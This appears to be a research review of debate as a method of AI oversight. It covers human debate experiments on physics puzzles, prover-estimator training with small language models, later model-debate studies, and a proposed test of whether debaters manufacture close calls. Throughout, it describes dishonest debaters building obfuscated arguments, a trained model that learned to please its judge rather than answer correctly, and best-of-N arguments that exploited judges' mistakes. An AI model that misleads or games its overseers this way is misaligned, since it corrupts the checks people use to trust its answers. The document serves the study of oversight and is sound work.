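The physics puzzles in OpenAI's 2019 debates came from the book *Thinking Physics*. At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers hired online judged the transcripts. The researchers worried that these workers rushed, so they tried clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate. Barnes and colleagues report that the debates still didn't work reliably. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

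One cause of failure was that the dishonest debater often controlled how everyone approached the puzzle. He broke it down in the wrong way, then made claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer within his framework. The honest debater seemed to do worse when she could only attack his case than when she presented her own.

The researchers therefore changed the rules so that both debaters simultaneously presented a case of two to four claims, then objected to parts of each other's case. A debater could concede or challenge an objection, and the next round was about one of the challenged objections. The researchers hadn't settled who should choose that objection, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

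By 2020 the researchers were also screening judges, who had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. If the wording of a puzzle was unclear, debaters could ask a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge and didn't see the debate.

### The ball and the pole

One puzzle is whether a ball on a string attached to a pole speeds up as the string winds around the pole. If we ignore friction, it doesn't, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion, which changes the ball's direction but not its speed.

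The string pulls the ball towards the edge of the pole instead of its centre, and this off-centre pull reduces the ball's angular momentum. It is therefore a mistake to compare the ball with a skater who spins faster when she pulls in her arms. A physicist who heard the argument in this form could point to the mistake.

The dishonest argument Barnes and Christiano published is much harder to answer because it is a tree of small claims. The judge has to accept two subclaims that together imply the ball speeds up, and further subclaims support each of those. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, so she knew the tree contained a mistake. But at the early splits she couldn't say which half it was in, and Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without checking every claim.

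A reader of their post noticed that the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument equally, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw and was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

The rules let the honest debater say that two claims couldn't both be true, even if she didn't know which was false. She could give the first claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and the second no chance if the first was true. The judge then learned that there was a contradiction, but not where the error was.

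Barnes might also have found the whole approach suspicious. She told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might notice that an argument from energy would usually be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

The debate about the ball therefore concerned a hidden flaw, not a close subclaim. The ball's speed was not near any threshold, and a debater who found the false step could explain why it was false. The researchers had looked for puzzles with one clearly right answer. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, for example, because videos showed what the springs did but none of the debaters could easily explain why.

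The nearest thing to a knife-edge crux comes from an honest argument about a puzzle called "Three bergs". Barnes and Christiano thought the honest debater would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one particular claim in her argument tree, because whoever wrote it hadn't thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. She would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. The physics wasn't too close to call, but she might have been unable to prove the claim to the judge. A dishonest debater who steered the debate to that claim would have gained as much as he would from a question that was too close to call.

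These debates are weak evidence about how often either tactic succeeds. *Debate update* gives no figures for how often judges were right. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that people can build obfuscated arguments in general. They had written several, looked them over and concluded that someone who practised could become good at writing them.

### Training a prover and an estimator

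Guan and Hou replaced the people with language models and trained them to play prover-estimator debate. Their questions came from QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover had to defend the claim that a given answer was correct.

The researchers started with a version of Meta's Llama model that has 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and later tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. The prover and estimator began as identical copies. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked the final subclaim several times, and a majority vote decided the result.

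Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every five batches. For each subclaim, the estimator's penalty was the square of the difference between the probability it gave and the larger models' verdict, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover was trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat rewarded behavior. Its reward favored finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and reaching correct final answers.

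Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its penalty fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence, which measures how far it had moved from its starting behaviour, stayed almost flat, so Guan and Hou think an untrained prover would have done about as well. The larger models were no better, although the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 rounds.

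In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the last one had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout, even though it had the passage. This resembles a series of knife-edge cruxes, but a probability of 0.5 can also come from an estimator that reads poorly. A model that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 per subclaim, which is the best it can do if it can't tell true subclaims from false ones and each kind is equally common.

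The training also differed from the theory. The estimator gave a probability for each subclaim, in some cases treating the subclaims as independent. An estimator that assumes independence can't represent the knowledge that exactly one of five coins is fake, and in the theory Bob uses this kind of knowledge to defend himself against obfuscation.

Guan and Hou call the failures structural rather than merely a matter of scale, but say that small models and limited computing power probably contributed. They kept the debates too shallow for the long chains of subclaims where obfuscation is most likely, and they didn't plant hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They don't think the results refute prover-estimator debate. Because the prover barely changed, the results also don't show whether a skilled prover would learn to create questions that are too close to call.

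### Later experiments with stronger models

The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common design for debate experiments, in which the debaters have read a short story and the judge hasn't. The debaters can quote passages that the judge knows to be genuine. Researchers compare the judge's accuracy with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and with accuracy under "consultancy", in which one adviser argues without an opponent for an assigned answer that has an even chance of being wrong.

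Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) that debate outperforms consultancy on code, logic and mathematics only if the judge is capable enough. They found an improvement above that level with three pairs of models, including one with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and Opus 4.5 as the judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when a single model was trained on a judge's scores for mathematics problems, its scores rose steadily, but its share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. The model was learning to please the judge, and training through debate reduced this problem.

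A method that takes less compute is to generate several arguments and keep the one the judge likes best. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that choosing the best of ten arguments raised accuracy by 20 to 40 per cent, but sometimes exploited the judge's mistakes. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the judges were weaker. Extra rounds of debate made the judges harder to exploit, but improving both debaters worked about as well as improving only the one who proposed an answer.

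These studies mainly measure whether debate leads to correct answers. A change in accuracy doesn't show whether a debater exploited the judge through a manufactured close call, confident language, or a mistake the judge tends to miss.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) comes closer by using the judge's probabilities. It compares how strongly the judge believes a model arguing for the true answer with how strongly the judge believes one arguing for the false answer. The score is the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, so probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.29. When two identical debaters argue at the same time, the probabilities add up to 1, so a judge who is 52 per cent sure of the truth gives a score of only 0.08.

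Such a score shows how close the verdict was, but not what made it close. In their small trial, models debated 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and some debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate did better than the alternatives, and the number of turns made no significant difference. But these problems leave little room to argue about cutoffs or what the question means.

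No published experiment has come to light that tests whether debaters manufacture close calls.

### Why accuracy can miss the problem

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that the experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. He thought this had discouraged researchers from studying the problem in detail, and he hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to probe it.

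Barnes agreed. She wanted well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a high standard of success, such as getting the right answer with very high reliability. If researchers instead ask whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin, they need many debates, so each has to be cheap and shallow. Irving said he had recently made the same point to Pfau about how Barnes's experiments differed from some of the later ones.

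A rough calculation supports her. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time would get at least 19 out of 20 debates right in about one in 1,900 sets of 20. Twenty careful debates are therefore enough to tell a mediocre protocol from a very reliable one. Researchers would need about 1,500 debates under each protocol to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 55 to 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

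Manufactured close calls could be even harder to detect from accuracy. Suppose honest answers normally win 90 per cent of debates, and a dishonest debater can turn one debate in 20 into a coin flip. Honest answers would then win 88 per cent, and researchers would need about 3,800 debates with the tactic and 3,800 without it to have the same chance of noticing the drop.

Pfau expects language models to carry over much of what they learn on checkable questions to looser ones, such as which experiment to run next. He thinks the practical value of debate depends on how hard it is to make models more reliable on these looser questions. His proposed "proof advice" dataset, made up of questions about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, is meant to stand in for such research advice.

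Each question in the dataset has a definite answer in the textbook, but which proof is more natural can be a close call. To use the dataset to study manufactured closeness, researchers would first have to separate the clear cases from the doubtful ones. They could ask several mathematicians which proof they would expect to find, and keep only the questions where nearly all of them agree and their answer matches the textbook's.

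### What a direct test would need

A direct test would start with questions known to be decided by a wide margin. Researchers could write reports of 60 invented drug studies and ask doctors who have read all of them whether the evidence supports the drug. They would keep only the sets of reports that the doctors agree clearly support it. Each set would also need a few ordinary gaps, such as rounded figures, and another defensible cutoff that would make the count close. Without these, a dishonest debater would have no way to make the decision turn on a close question.

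The researchers would reward one debater for persuading the judge of the wrong answer, and would let her write the subclaims, choose the cutoffs and decide which studies count. In a second set of debates, they would impose a sensible way of splitting the question. If the wrong answer won more often when the debater could choose the framing, that freedom would be helping her, though she might be using it to hide flaws rather than to create close calls.

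The researchers would record the final crux of every debate and its margin. If the crux was whether a study found a fall of at least five points, they would compare how far the reported figure is from five with how precise it is. A reported fall of "5.0, rounded" would count as a knife-edge case, whereas 7.2 would be clear enough to decide. For cruxes without numbers, they could ask several experts to judge the subclaim separately and see how evenly they split.

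Experimenters could test whether a crux is too close to call or the argument is obfuscated by giving the honest debater all the evidence, expert help and as much time as she wants. If she can then prove her side of the crux, or find a false claim elsewhere in the argument, her difficulty came from a hidden flaw or a shortage of time. If she still can't do either, and everyone agrees on what the words mean, the crux was probably too close to call.

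Recording the margin would also mean the experiment needed far fewer debates. If a model's debates ended on a knife-edge crux 30 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 10 per cent of the time when it defended the right one, about 60 debates of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

The model also has to be good at defending wrong answers. Telling it to lie may not be enough, since models argue more persuasively for what they believe, according to the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Researchers could train the model against the judge, or have it write ten arguments and keep the most persuasive, and then check whether the margins shrink as it wins more often. If it never gets better at winning with the wrong answer (Guan and Hou's prover hardly changed), researchers would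 learn little from wide margins at the end of its debates about what a more skilful debater would do.
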